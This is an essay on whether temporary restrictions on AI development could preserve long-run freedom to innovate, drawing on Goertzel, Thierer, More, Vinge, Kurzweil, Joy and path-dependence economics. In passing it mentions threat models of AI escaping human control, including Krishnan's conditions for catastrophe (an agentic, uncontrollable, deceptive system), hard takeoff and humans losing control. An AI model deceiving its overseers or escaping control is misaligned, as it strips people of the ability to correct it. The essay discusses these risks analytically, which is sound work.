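# Whether temporary restrictions on AI development can secure long-run freedom to innovate

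## The argument and its six premises

Some people who value free innovation accept limits on AI development now because they expect an unrestricted race to superhuman AI to end that freedom permanently. They argue that a short loss of freedom may be necessary to keep it for a long time, even though they would normally oppose a law that stops people from inventing without permission.

Temporary restrictions are legal or agreed limits on AI development that their makers intend to lift on a set date or once some condition holds (the exit condition). A pause is a temporary restriction that stops a whole class of work, such as training any model above a certain size. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called for a delay until 2040 in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Its researchers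 think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They want the delay because of the danger, not to protect innovation, but it is still a temporary restriction in the sense used here.

Fishermen who want to fish for the rest of their lives may vote to close a fishery for five years. This makes sense only if they believe that the stock is near collapse, that it would not recover from a collapse, that the fishery will reopen, and that five years will make a difference. The case for restricting AI for the sake of innovation requires a similar but longer list of beliefs.

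### The premises

1. A singularity (a transition driven by greater-than-human intelligence, after which change is too fast or too strange for earlier forecasts to hold) is likely enough to plan for.
2. Without restrictions, people could lose the freedom to innovate for good.
3. After a safe transition, the world would no longer need tight controls.
4. Governments may restrict people living now for this end.
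5. The restrictions would end.
6. The restrictions would improve the odds of lasting freedom by more than they cost.

If all six hold, people who value the freedom to innovate have reason to accept the restrictions.

Most of these premises are predictions. Premise 2 is a prediction of lock-in, an outcome that is practically irreversible for a very long time. Premise 4 is a moral claim. One way to defend it is the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's "long-term liberalism", which gives weight to the freedom of future people. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. If dangerous inventions keep appearing after the transition, the controls have to stay, and the years of restriction may have made people safer but not freer. Premise 5 matters for a related reason. A restriction that nobody ever lifts causes the loss of freedom that its supporters feared.

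This argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion, and none of those named below is responsible for the whole argument.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), makes a closely related argument from five premises: (1) nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; (2) small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources; (3) humans are losing the capacity to monitor and forestall such groups; (4) a mildly superhuman guardian AI is easier to build than a technology that would reliably produce a good singularity; and (5) a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. Goertzel concluded that trying to build the guardian is probably a good idea. His "AI Nanny" would have worldwide surveillance, a massive contingent of robots, a mandate to prevent technologies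 that threaten its mission, and an instruction to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He dislikes the idea because he hates bosses and anything else that restricts his freedom, but he accepts it for the same reason he accepts government.

That also trades present freedom for a better future. But Goertzel would use a machine, and he doubts that government agencies could do the job. He aims for a singularity that suits human values, and freedom to innovate would be at most one of them. He doesn't hold premise 3 either, since he says he has no idea what happens after the 200 years. The abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a nanny that either delays the singularity or prevents it forever. Those outcomes are opposites for freedom to innovate, and a single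 design choice determines which one occurs.

### Permission and ability

Freedom to innovate can mean that nobody forbids people from developing and using new technology. In a more demanding sense, it can mean that people are able to develop and use it.

The writers who have most developed the idea of freedom to innovate define it as permission. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Adam Thierer (2014) argued that the law should by default let people experiment with new technologies and business models, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. His leading example is the internet, where commercial use was prohibited until 1989. MIT warned students in a 1982 handbook for the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, that sending e-mail for profit or politics could get the university into serious trouble. After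 the internet opened to commerce in the early 1990s, people built online shops, search engines and social networks without asking anyone for approval. The doctrine still leaves many laws in place. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), Thierer observed that most people who use the phrase want slightly more freedom for innovators and rarely call for abolishing any law or agency.

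The philosopher Max More starts from a similar premise in *The Proactionary Principle*. He states in the principle's first clause that people's freedom to innovate technologically is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction. He drafted the principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization.

A person can have permission to innovate but lack the ability, like a chemist who has no laboratory. Everyone could end up in a similar position if AI systems came to hold nearly all resources and do all the thinking that mattered. Even if every law protecting inventors remained in force, no human would be able to invent anything important.

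The choice between the two senses of freedom changes how hard the premises are to defend. If freedom means only permission, the world just described counts as free, and premise 2 covers only the danger that some person, government or machine will take charge and forbid innovation. If freedom includes ability, it can be lost in many more ways, but a "safe transition" must also deliver much more than an absence of prohibitions. The restrictions also take away more freedom in this sense, because they deprive people who have no interest in building AI of useful tools. A defender of the argument cannot include ability when assessing the dangers to freedom and then ignore it when assessing what the restrictions take away.

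### Why defenders of free innovation oppose precaution

More and Thierer both define their positions against the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting under scientific uncertainty that has no single agreed wording. Both quote the statement from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin: when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. More's longer quotation also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder. It covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and its only requirement is that a lack of full certainty not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

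Max More rejects all versions of the precautionary principle, though his objections are strongest against the Wingspread version. Someone who wants to restrict AI because of an irreversible loss of freedom needs only something like the Rio version, which already includes an irreversibility condition and a cost test.

The central objection to precaution is that people learn what a technology does by using it and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that requires proof of safety beforehand prevents the trials that would provide that proof. Thierer adds in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that such a rule also misses unforeseen harms, since only experience reveals them. Precaution can also stop inventions from ever appearing, and nobody notices their absence. More thinks the precautionary principle would have blocked chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays had earlier generations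 applied it widely.

More's alternative leaves some room for restrictions. More (2006) described the proactionary principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. It calls for measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, with a full account of the measures' own drawbacks. A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds an instruction to the first draft, called "Renew and Refresh", to create a trigger that makes decision makers revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed. This is close to an exit condition, but it requires them only to reconsider the restriction, not to end it.

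### What an irreversible loss changes

The case for trial and error assumes that somebody will still be around to correct the error, which is true of nearly every technology. Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who called mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". If a mistake cannot be corrected, the reasoning no longer applies, for reasons that a believer in experiment ought to accept. The possibility of such a mistake is supposed to reverse the usual verdict in the case of AI. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, a reply to an essay by More, distinguishes harm from ruin. He thinks regulators should let local failures happen so that people grow wiser, but he wants a different approach, which he calls responsible development, when a failure could be global and final.

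Thierer accepts such an exception. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Because the list uses "or", irreversibility alone would seem to be enough, but he applies the test more strictly than that. He supports precaution for autonomous weapons, because he finds it abundantly clear that their unrestricted use would be catastrophic, and opposes it for the vast majority of AI, whose failures he expects to be mundane. He does not consider superintelligence in that discussion. He asks critics for a proper risk analysis rather than a hypothesis, so he and a supporter of temporary restrictions disagree largely about the evidence for the first two premises.

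More's principle can be used to argue for or against the restriction. It gives irreversible effects priority over transient ones, which favors the restriction. But it also puts immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and a skeptic will say that the loss of all future innovation is distant, uncertain and hypothetical. More himself accepts some slowing. In a comment under Wood's post, he pointed out that he had proposed measures, including liability and insurance, that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He objected to a central department of AI, arguing that regulators respond to their own incentives and that industries capture them, and he gave the American nuclear regulator as the classic example.

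Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly pro-AI, reports that in a January 2026 debate More also stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence, since everyone now living is dying of old age and such a system might help. A civilization can resume development after a ten-year pause, but the deaths that occur during it are irreversible. The argument therefore has to claim that the permanent end of free innovation is a far larger loss than the irreversible losses that delay brings.

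*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, aimed at people who call themselves pro-technology but make a single exception for AI. It argues that if AI comes to drive nearly all growth, stopping it amounts to stopping technology, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held up most of what came after. A commenter answered that growth would still accelerate to above 5 percent a year if AI stayed at its 2027 level, because firms would keep adapting existing systems to robotics and other uses. The essayist was very skeptical. The electricity comparison is strongest against a permanent pause, since a ten-year delay in 1880 would have done great harm but would not have prevented the technological progress of the twentieth century.

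The essayist's second, more fundamental point is that AI successors might carry on discovery and adventure without us. Hunter-gatherers could have seen farming as the end of the world, and it did end their world, but the human species went on. If AI successors did carry on this way, innovation could flourish without any human part in it, and premise 2 would describe only a change in who innovates. The argument must therefore assume that human freedom to innovate matters in itself, apart from how much innovation there is. Most people who find the argument attractive presumably believe this already, but they should state it.

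Wood and More also disagreed about how to combine probabilities, which matters for all six premises. More had quoted Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for AI catastrophe (the system must be agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and so on), and multiplying eight probabilities gives a small number. Wood answered that the probabilities should be added because there are many separate routes to catastrophe. Adding overstates the total where the routes overlap, but he is right that additional routes make catastrophe more likely. More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and he granted that adding makes sense across the full range of AI risks. Wood's reasoning applies to premise 2, since there may be several ways to lose the freedom to innovate and one is enough. The argument as a whole is more like Krishnan's list, because it needs all six premises to be true. If each had an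 independent 80 percent chance of being true, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent and it is harder to assign a probability to a moral claim than to a forecast. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### Two arguments that resemble it

The more common argument for restricting AI is that people want to survive. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports restraint when safety requires it but acknowledges the drawbacks. Restraint may cede ground to authoritarian regimes or provoke a backlash. It may also create an overhang, in which unused progress builds up and arrives all at once when the restraint ends.

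People can accept that case without caring about innovation, though some of its supporters do care. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream from June 2026, Liron Shapira agreed when his host described him as a techno-optimist libertarian. He welcomed the government's action against Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, as proof that a pause is possible, though he thought the officials had acted for bad reasons. He would stop development now, keep every existing model, and perhaps resume once researchers have some theory of what a superintelligence would want. But he wants a pause because he believes humans will lose control of AI and may not survive. An argument from survival doesn't need premise 3, because permanent controls are bearable if the alternative is death, and it can treat premise 5 as a hope. With fewer premises, it is easier to defend than the argument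 from innovation, but it gives innovators no assurance that they will regain the freedom they lose.

Other advocates of restriction deliberately make no such promise. In *Close the gates* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued against building superhuman general-purpose AI in the next few years and left open whether anyone ever should. In a later version, *Keep The Future Human*, he holds that humanity can get almost everything it wants from "Tool AI", systems that stay short of general intelligence. Many kinds of innovation would continue under his proposal. If the restriction on general-purpose AI lasted forever, he could consider the policy a success, but someone who had accepted it for the sake of free innovation would have lost at least part of what it was supposed to protect.

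All of these people could support the same bill this year, but they would start to disagree when the condition for lifting the restrictions was close to being met. A legislator who wants the freedom-minded among them to sign therefore has to settle in advance the terms on which the restrictions will end.

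## What Vinge and Kurzweil say a singularity is, and what each implies for restrictions

The argument's first premise is that a singularity is likely enough to plan for. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, did the most to spread the idea. Vinge expected a sudden break after which humans no longer run the world, while Kurzweil expects a continuous acceleration in which humans merge with their machines. Both thought that broad bans on research would fail. People who accept restrictions for the sake of later innovation therefore share these writers' expectation of enormous change but disagree with them about how to respond.

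### Good's feedback argument

Both men drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He meant a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, and he reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
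2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines can do the same, and the process leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

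Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 needs a further assumption, because each machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, with gains that shrink every time until they hardly matter. Suppose, in a simple model that none of these writers uses, that the level of machine intelligence *I* grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ, where *c* is a positive constant and *k* measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own improvement. If *k* equals 1, intelligence grows by the same percentage every year. If *k* is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though in reality some physical limit would intervene first. If *k* is less than 1, intelligence keeps growing, but the percentage falls every year. Good's explosion requires a *k* of at least 1, and his four steps don't rule out a lower value.

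Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people *need* to make. People might therefore remain free to invent after it, although a machine could do it better. Good also didn't advocate delay, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Vinge's break

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users; people and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.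 The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on hardware's steady improvement over the previous decades. Because enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for three decades, he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves a little over four years.

Vinge expected the change to be fast by analogy with human evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by letting creatures live or die. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that could run such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace us in the same way, and he saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent minds in even less time. In the formula, he was assuming that *k*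 is greater than 1.

Vinge also thought that nobody could predict what would follow the singularity. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer. Faster thinking alone would not make the future so hard to predict. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought most speculation about superintelligence went no further than that. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He also described minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds. Freedom to innovate also assumes such minds, because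 permission to innovate has to belong to someone.

Vinge was just as pessimistic about prohibition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that building rules into machines strict enough to make them safe would make them less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favor.

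Vinge's conclusion is easy to accept if one country bans the work while its rivals continue. But he claimed that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, and his only support for this was how large the advantages are. Governments that could verify that nobody else was advancing would have less reason to advance themselves. A temporary restriction is also easier to achieve than a permanent ban, because it can succeed even if somebody eventually builds the machine, as long as the delay is long enough to be useful.

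Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he left some room for human choice because people are the ones who start it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger however large it is, and wrote that we are free to set the initial conditions so that events unfold in less harmful ways. He admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. This is the part of his essay that supports early steering, and it resembles the idea of path dependence, in which early events influence which later outcomes are possible.

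In a later talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished soft and hard takeoffs. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours. He thought a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. He said it could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of a military arms race. He compared it to an avalanche, which comes without obvious warning, and said it might be beyond any rational planning. Early steering can therefore help only if people do it before they have clear evidence that they need to.

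Vinge still considered bans on research futile in 2005. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he recommended intelligence amplification, technology that makes people more capable. It might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up as events accelerated, and the internet could bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to advise. This would protect people's ability to innovate as well as their permission to do so. A friend objected that human brains were shaped by millions of years of violent evolution, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge took the objection seriously. He answered that as many people as possible should benefit from the research, and that governments should encourage public work because they cannot ban secret military research.

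### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil starts from the history of technology rather than from a future machine. His law has two feedback loops. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, but then another replaces it.

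Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 could buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth continued as engineers moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He predicted that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 at the latest and that another method would then take over.

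From such trends he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 14,800. The result depends much more on whether the doubling continues for a hundred years than on how the decades are added up.

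Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. He says growth will still be mathematically finite at every moment and will look vertical only to people whose own intelligence stays the same, but he expects human intelligence to increase. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a skeptical account of his forecasts, quotes his prediction that by 2045 we will multiply our effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence we have created. He has also said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can.

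Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, so he rejects the idea that nobody can understand what comes after the singularity. He thinks we can already make meaningful statements about it, the most important being that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization. But he doesn't promise that people as they are now will be in charge. He writes that progress will get out of our control and that our belief that we can switch it off is an illusion. To humans who decline enhancement, the superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" that use a trivial part of their power to satisfy human needs. Those humans might have every legal right to innovate, but only the people who merged would be free to innovate in the more demanding sense.

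### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, posed the clearest test of Kurzweil's views on restriction. In *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began the day he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American government's decision to give up biological weapons.

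Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments are inevitable and that the right response is ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In an essay the following year, Kurzweil argued more fully that broad relinquishment would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases. It would also be very hard to define, because nanotechnology is the end result of a general trend toward smaller devices, to which countless separate projects contribute. And it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have all the expertise. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, by a co-founder of the magazine *Extropy*, was harsher and called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.

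Kurzweil nevertheless accepted some prohibitions. He said that he and Joy disagreed only about how finely to draw the limits, and he supported "fine grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which researchers would agree not to build physical machines that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another option was to require such machines to get their replication codes from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance. He took some comfort from how computer viruses had been handled, because defenders had kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefit of computers and no one had proposed abolishing networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses are not deadly by saying that society would respond much more seriously to a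 deadly threat.

Kurzweil would forbid a few things, apparently for as long as they stay dangerous, whereas the pause examined here would be broad but temporary. Consistent with this view, he did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) argued that the criterion was too vague to be practical, that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, and that AI had great benefits to offer in medicine, education and energy. He thought more tailored measures could address the signers' safety concerns. These objections do not rule out a restriction with a precise threshold and participation by all the leading developers, though his point about the benefits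 would still apply.

### What follows for freedom afterwards

If the future is as opaque as Vinge claimed in 1993, nobody can promise that restricting AI now will secure freedom later. A government could delay AI for ten years, everyone could behave well during the delay, and the world that followed might still have no place for anything we would call innovation. But complete opacity would also undermine the fear that motivates the restriction, because a person who knows nothing about the world afterwards has no more reason to expect tyranny than liberty. It would make the avalanche remark pointless too, since nobody can choose better initial conditions without some idea of where they lead.

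Vinge can't have meant that the world after the singularity is completely unknowable, then, and his 2005 talk makes the more moderate claim that whatever comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. If so, people might be able to foresee that some starting points, such as an arms race between militaries, are worse than others, without being able to describe the world that follows from a good one. The moderate claim therefore supports steering away from particular dangers. It gives much weaker support to the third premise, that a safe transition leads to a world without tight controls, because that premise requires a fairly detailed prediction about the period Vinge considered hardest to predict.

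Kurzweil's account makes the third premise look more secure, because people come out of the transition recognizably the same, with greater powers. But it weakens the second premise. If the growth of intelligence continues human civilization, an unrestricted transition has no special tendency to end the freedom to innovate, and the restrictions protect people from something that probably won't happen. Kurzweil did admit grave dangers, including governments or extremists using tiny robots to monitor and control people's thoughts. A reader who accepts his curve but takes such dangers more seriously than he does could still accept the second premise.

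His curve also makes delay look very harmful. Suppose, in the decade-by-decade calculation above, that all technical progress had stopped for the first ten years of the century and then resumed from where it left off. By 2100 people would have had 10,220 years of progress instead of 20,460, so a one-decade pause would have halved the century's achievements. They would still have reached 20,460 by 2110. The halving seems more important if one is thinking of the people alive in 2100, and the ten-year delay seems more important if one is thinking of civilization over a very long future. Someone who fears the permanent loss of innovation is thinking about the long future, and on that scale ten years is a small loss, though More's point about the people who die in the meantime still stands. A restriction on advanced AI alone would stop far less than all progress.

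### Objections to both forecasts

The most common complaint about Kurzweil is that he extends a trend far beyond his evidence. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argues that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. On Bess's reading of the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, the next equal step would take fourteen years, and the one after that seven. If the intervals keep halving, their sum is 14 + 7 + 3.5 + …, which never exceeds 28, so an infinite number of twentieth centuries' worth of progress would have to take place before 2028. Kurzweil can reply that he never meant the series literally, since he says growth stays finite. But then the halving has to stop at some point, and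 we can't work out when from his law of accelerating returns.

Kurzweil's answer to such doubts is that a new method has always replaced an exhausted one. That is true of the five computing technologies on his chart, but five cases are not many, and he chose the quantity after seeing that it had grown. World population growth was also accelerating in the middle of the twentieth century, and it has since slowed. Cheaper computing is also only an input. Vinge suggested that one way the singularity might fail to happen is that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, and exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in useful results. His 1993 essay had described the outcome of such a failure as very powerful hardware with no runaway,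 a golden age and also an end of progress, so people who care about innovation could be disappointed even if no singularity happens.

Economic objections apply to Vinge, Kurzweil and Good. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the problems get harder as the researchers get better. Computers have made chip engineers far more productive, but much of that gain has gone into keeping up with harder designs. In the formula, rising difficulty lowers *k*, possibly to below 1. A faster mind also has to wait for things that do not speed up with it, such as experiments, factories, customers and courts. And if cleverer machines make research cheaper only once, output jumps but the growth rate does not rise permanently.

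All this makes a soft takeoff more likely relative to a hard one, though it doesn't show that a singularity is impossible. A slow transition reduces the need to restrict anything in advance, because people have time to notice trouble and correct it. But it also gives governments time to agree on a restriction and find out whether it works, which they could hardly do in 100 hours.

The dog comparison also has a weakness. Humans can follow abstract explanations, which dogs cannot, and groups of humans already build and manage systems that no single member understands. People might grasp a good deal about minds much more capable than theirs if someone explained it patiently. We can already make some predictions. As far as physicists know, no mind will send a signal faster than light. If many superhuman agents compete for the same resources, economics will probably explain part of their behavior.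 Such predictions fall well short of telling us whether humans will be free to invent, but planning is easier if predictions become gradually less reliable further into the future than if they become impossible past a certain point.

### How to tell whether the feedback has begun

Good and Vinge could only speculate about machines that improve machines. Once AI systems take part in AI research, people can look for this feedback loop directly, but the share of research that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. Suppose AI instantly finishes three quarters of a laboratory's work, measured by the time it used to take people. The remaining quarter still takes as long as before, so the laboratory completes its projects four times as fast. It cannot go faster until AI takes over some of the rest. The real gain may be smaller, since people also have to check what the AI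 produces. The amount of code AI writes is an even weaker measure, because AI may write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

Accelerating progress doesn't settle the matter either. In the formula, growth can accelerate because *k* is greater than 1, which is what Good had in mind, or because *c* is rising, as it would if companies hired more researchers and bought more chips every year. Only the first is self-sustaining. One could distinguish them by checking whether progress kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. If it didn't, governments could slow AI by limiting chips, and could wait for fairly strong evidence of danger before doing so. If it did, limits on new chips would no longer be enough, and a restriction would probably have to be in place before progress became self-sustaining.

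## How freedom could be lost for good: path dependence and lock-in

A singularity could come quickly or slowly and still leave people free to invent. The argument's second premise is that without restrictions they could lose this freedom for good, and "for good" is the hardest part to defend. Rulers have suppressed new technologies before, and people have later taken them up again. A defender of the premise has to explain how early events limit later choices and why the effect of those events would not wear off.

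### How an early lead grows

A simple model called the Pólya urn shows why early events can matter more than late ones. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. Every red draw makes red more likely the next time, and early draws change the odds most because the urn holds fewer balls. The share of red balls eventually settles, with all values between 0 and 100 percent equally likely, so the average is 50 percent.

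Suppose someone adds two extra red balls before the first draw. The urn then starts with three red balls and one blue, and the expected long-run share of red rises to 75 percent. If they wait until the urn holds 50 balls of each color, adding the same two raises the expected share to only 52/102, or about 51 percent. Raising it to 75 percent at that stage would take 100 extra red balls.

These figures are easy to calculate because the draws do not favor either color on average. With *r* red balls and *b* blue ones, the next ball is red with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), so the expected share of red after the draw is

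*r*/(*r* + *b*) × (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 1) + *b*/(*r* + *b*) × *r*/(*r* + *b* + 1) = *r*/(*r* + *b*),

which is the same as before. Only someone who adds balls from outside can change the expected share, and two balls make up half of the small urn but only about a fiftieth of the large one.

Acting early doesn't guarantee the result. Even with three red balls and one blue at the start, blue ends up in the majority one time in eight. People who act early also have to choose when they know least about the options. The model applies to restrictions as much as to AI. An early licensing law attracts officials, lawyers and firms that come to depend on it, so its unintended effects may grow along with its intended ones.

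Both colors survive in the urn, but the economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied choices in which one option ends up with everything. His simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have no preference for the left or right side of the road. Each driver gains by using the side that most others use, so a chance event, such as a dog running into the road at the right moment, can put one side far enough ahead that everybody ends up driving on it.

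Arthur's main model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose that a buyer's preference is worth 3 units and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1. At first, buyers choose the technology they prefer. Once A is 4 adopters ahead, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A, and from then on everyone chooses A. Each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, so one technology eventually gets 4 ahead, after 16 buyers on average.

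The winning technology may be the worse one in the long run. Nobody can predict the winner from buyers' preferences, because it depends on the order in which buyers arrive. Once a technology is locked in, a small subsidy for its rival will not change the outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that buyers' expectations about what later buyers will choose can make the lock-in worse. Railways are a real case of increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

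In *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?* (1994), the economic historian Paul David extended this reasoning from machines to institutions. Shared experience gives people consistent expectations of one another, which lets them coordinate without a central director. An organization also needs channels and codes for passing on information, which David compared to long-lived equipment. Members may therefore keep an institution even when they can imagine a better one, because no one gains by following new rules alone.

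### Whether bad lock-ins last

The standard example of a bad lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 David argued that the QWERTY layout is much worse than August Dvorak's. Few people learn Dvorak's layout because machines that use it are hard to find, which is in turn because so few people learn it. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reject the example on historical grounds, and they think lock-ins of this kind are rare.

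Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a lasting choice can be harmless, or can turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count it as a real failure only if people knew about a better alternative and could feasibly have adopted it, after counting the cost of arranging the change. They doubt that such alternatives stay unused for long, since anyone who sees one can profit by moving people to it.

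In a numerical example of Arthur's, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B is better once enough people use it. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the choice as one between two towns competing for firms. The landowners in town B can offer cheap leases to early arrivals and recover the money from later ones. With 100 firms expected, B's owners could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such offers and A's owners only 1,450, so the better town should win. The history of video recorders fits this account. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS tapes played for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977.

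Liebowitz and Margolis's test is demanding when applied to AI restrictions. Somebody has to be able to tell now that an unrestricted transition would lead to a worse outcome, and the restrictions' benefits have to outweigh all their harms. The possibility that people may one day regret an unrestricted transition isn't enough.

Their optimism about markets is harder to apply to the outcomes premise 2 describes. Landowners can rescue town B because they are free to own property, make offers and start something new, and those outcomes would remove these freedoms. No entrepreneur can pay a dictator's subjects to switch to a competing government, and nobody can profit from reversing human extinction. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their finding to private markets and wrote that less is known about other settings.

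The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. Officeholders can use their authority to change the rules in their own favor. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and they can't switch legal systems as they would switch suppliers. People also design constitutions to be hard to change. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's related point that the parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it hard to undo so that it binds them.

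Path dependence also limits people who are legally free. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that training, peer review and grants keep scientists within inherited frameworks when better ones exist. This thesis is hard to test because Mabrok can't produce the better frameworks. But if it is even partly right, earlier choices always limit freedom to innovate, so premise 2 has to describe a far larger loss than these ordinary limits.

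### What AI might add

Most political path dependence lasts for decades or centuries. Premise 2 needs something that lasts much longer, and even people who find this plausible have struggled to show how it could happen. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this century could shape the very long future, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

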